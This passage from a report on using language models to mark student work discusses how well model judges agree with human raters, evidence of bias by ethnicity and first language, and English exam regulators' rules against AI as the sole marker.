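Baumartz and colleagues had more encouraging results, although they used only models that a university could run on its own computers, which kept students' work private. For each of 103 criteria, including an overall score for each task, they replaced one human rater with a model and checked whether alpha for the group fell. They tested 15 models and 523 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination kept or raised agreement on 91 criteria. At least one combination passed the alternative annotator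 test, described earlier, on 90 criteria.

Those figures are the best result for each criterion, which the researchers chose after seeing all the results. They tested 20,464 replacements, about 200 per criterion, and only 14.6% kept or raised agreement. With that many attempts, some successes were probably luck. Replacing an unusually inconsistent rater could also raise agreement even if the model wasn't especially good. The researchers present the best results as an upper bound, and a university would need to test its chosen combination on new responses to find out how well it works.

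The rubric also made the judge's task easier. Most criteria were yes/no questions, such as whether the student had named a particular diagnosis, and the responses were usually under 300 words. For the economics tasks, some of the best prompts included a transcript of the raters' training meeting. The transcript may have given the models some of the guidance that university rubrics leave out.

### Bias by ethnicity and first language

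A judge can agree well with markers overall and still be unfair to one group of students. In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT scored the same essay by an eight- or nine-year-old twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they described the student as "White" or "Black". The "White" student got 1 out of 2 and the "Black" student got 0. The feedback described the errors as "several" in one case and "numerous" in the other.

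This one pair can't show how often ChatGPT discriminates. A judge that gave the essay 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the label, would still give the "White" student the higher score in 25% of such pairs. A proper test would score many essays several times each with each label and report the average difference.

Removing names and labels doesn't rule out bias, because a model may infer a student's background from the writing. Corsi and colleagues cite two studies in which machine scores varied with gender, race or first language, and the bias was strongest when the model inferred the student's background correctly. Their own study didn't compare groups of students. But if their models reward complex sentences, students writing in a second language could lose marks for simpler sentences that the human markers may not penalise.

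Older methods can be biased too. Baumartz and colleagues cite a non-LLM system for scoring scientific arguments that gave lower ratings to English learners. Williamson notes that a fine-tuned LLM can learn biases from the human marks it trains on, as well as from its original training data.

A university can compare the average gap between machine and human marks for different groups of students, but this can't reliably detect small biases in small courses. If the gaps have a standard deviation of nine marks, close to the figure in Corsi and colleagues' study, and there are 100 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 marks, so a bias of two marks could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that the human markers share with the machine, so the university should have people mark a sample of essays without knowing who wrote them.

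### What exam regulators allow

In England, an exam board can't use AI as the only marker. Tes' *Exams* reports that Ofqual told boards this in September 2023, because its rules require human judgement and AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Williamson's paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026, confirms that this still applies and says using AI as the primary marker would also break the rules. Ofqual's rules cover GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications, but not university degrees.

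The rule follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes this definition and applies the rule to all of Gateway's qualifications, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ordinary computer marking is different because, in its 2024 policy on AI, Ofqual doesn't count a system as AI if human experts have clearly set its marking rules and it can't adapt beyond them.

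Appeals are another obstacle. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students in important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also warned that the appeals system would be difficult to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). As noted earlier, an LLM judge's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the mark.

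Other exams have long used more automation. Hua and colleagues list the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), used for graduate admissions, and the TOEFL test of English among the exams that use automated scoring. These exams set similar tasks to many people, so it is practical for their organisers to build and check a scoring system for each task.

Williamson is more positive about using AI to check human marking, and Ofqual supports research on this. For example, a judge could mark every script and flag those on which it disagrees with the human marker for a second person to look at. But a judge whose marks are closer to the middle than human marks would mostly flag the best and worst work. In Corsi and colleagues' results, it would be normal for a judge to give 63 to an essay that a person gave 75, but unusual for it to give 50 to one that a person gave 62, although both gaps are 12 marks.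 The exam board should therefore work out the judge's usual mark for each human mark and flag the scripts where the judge's actual mark is furthest from it.
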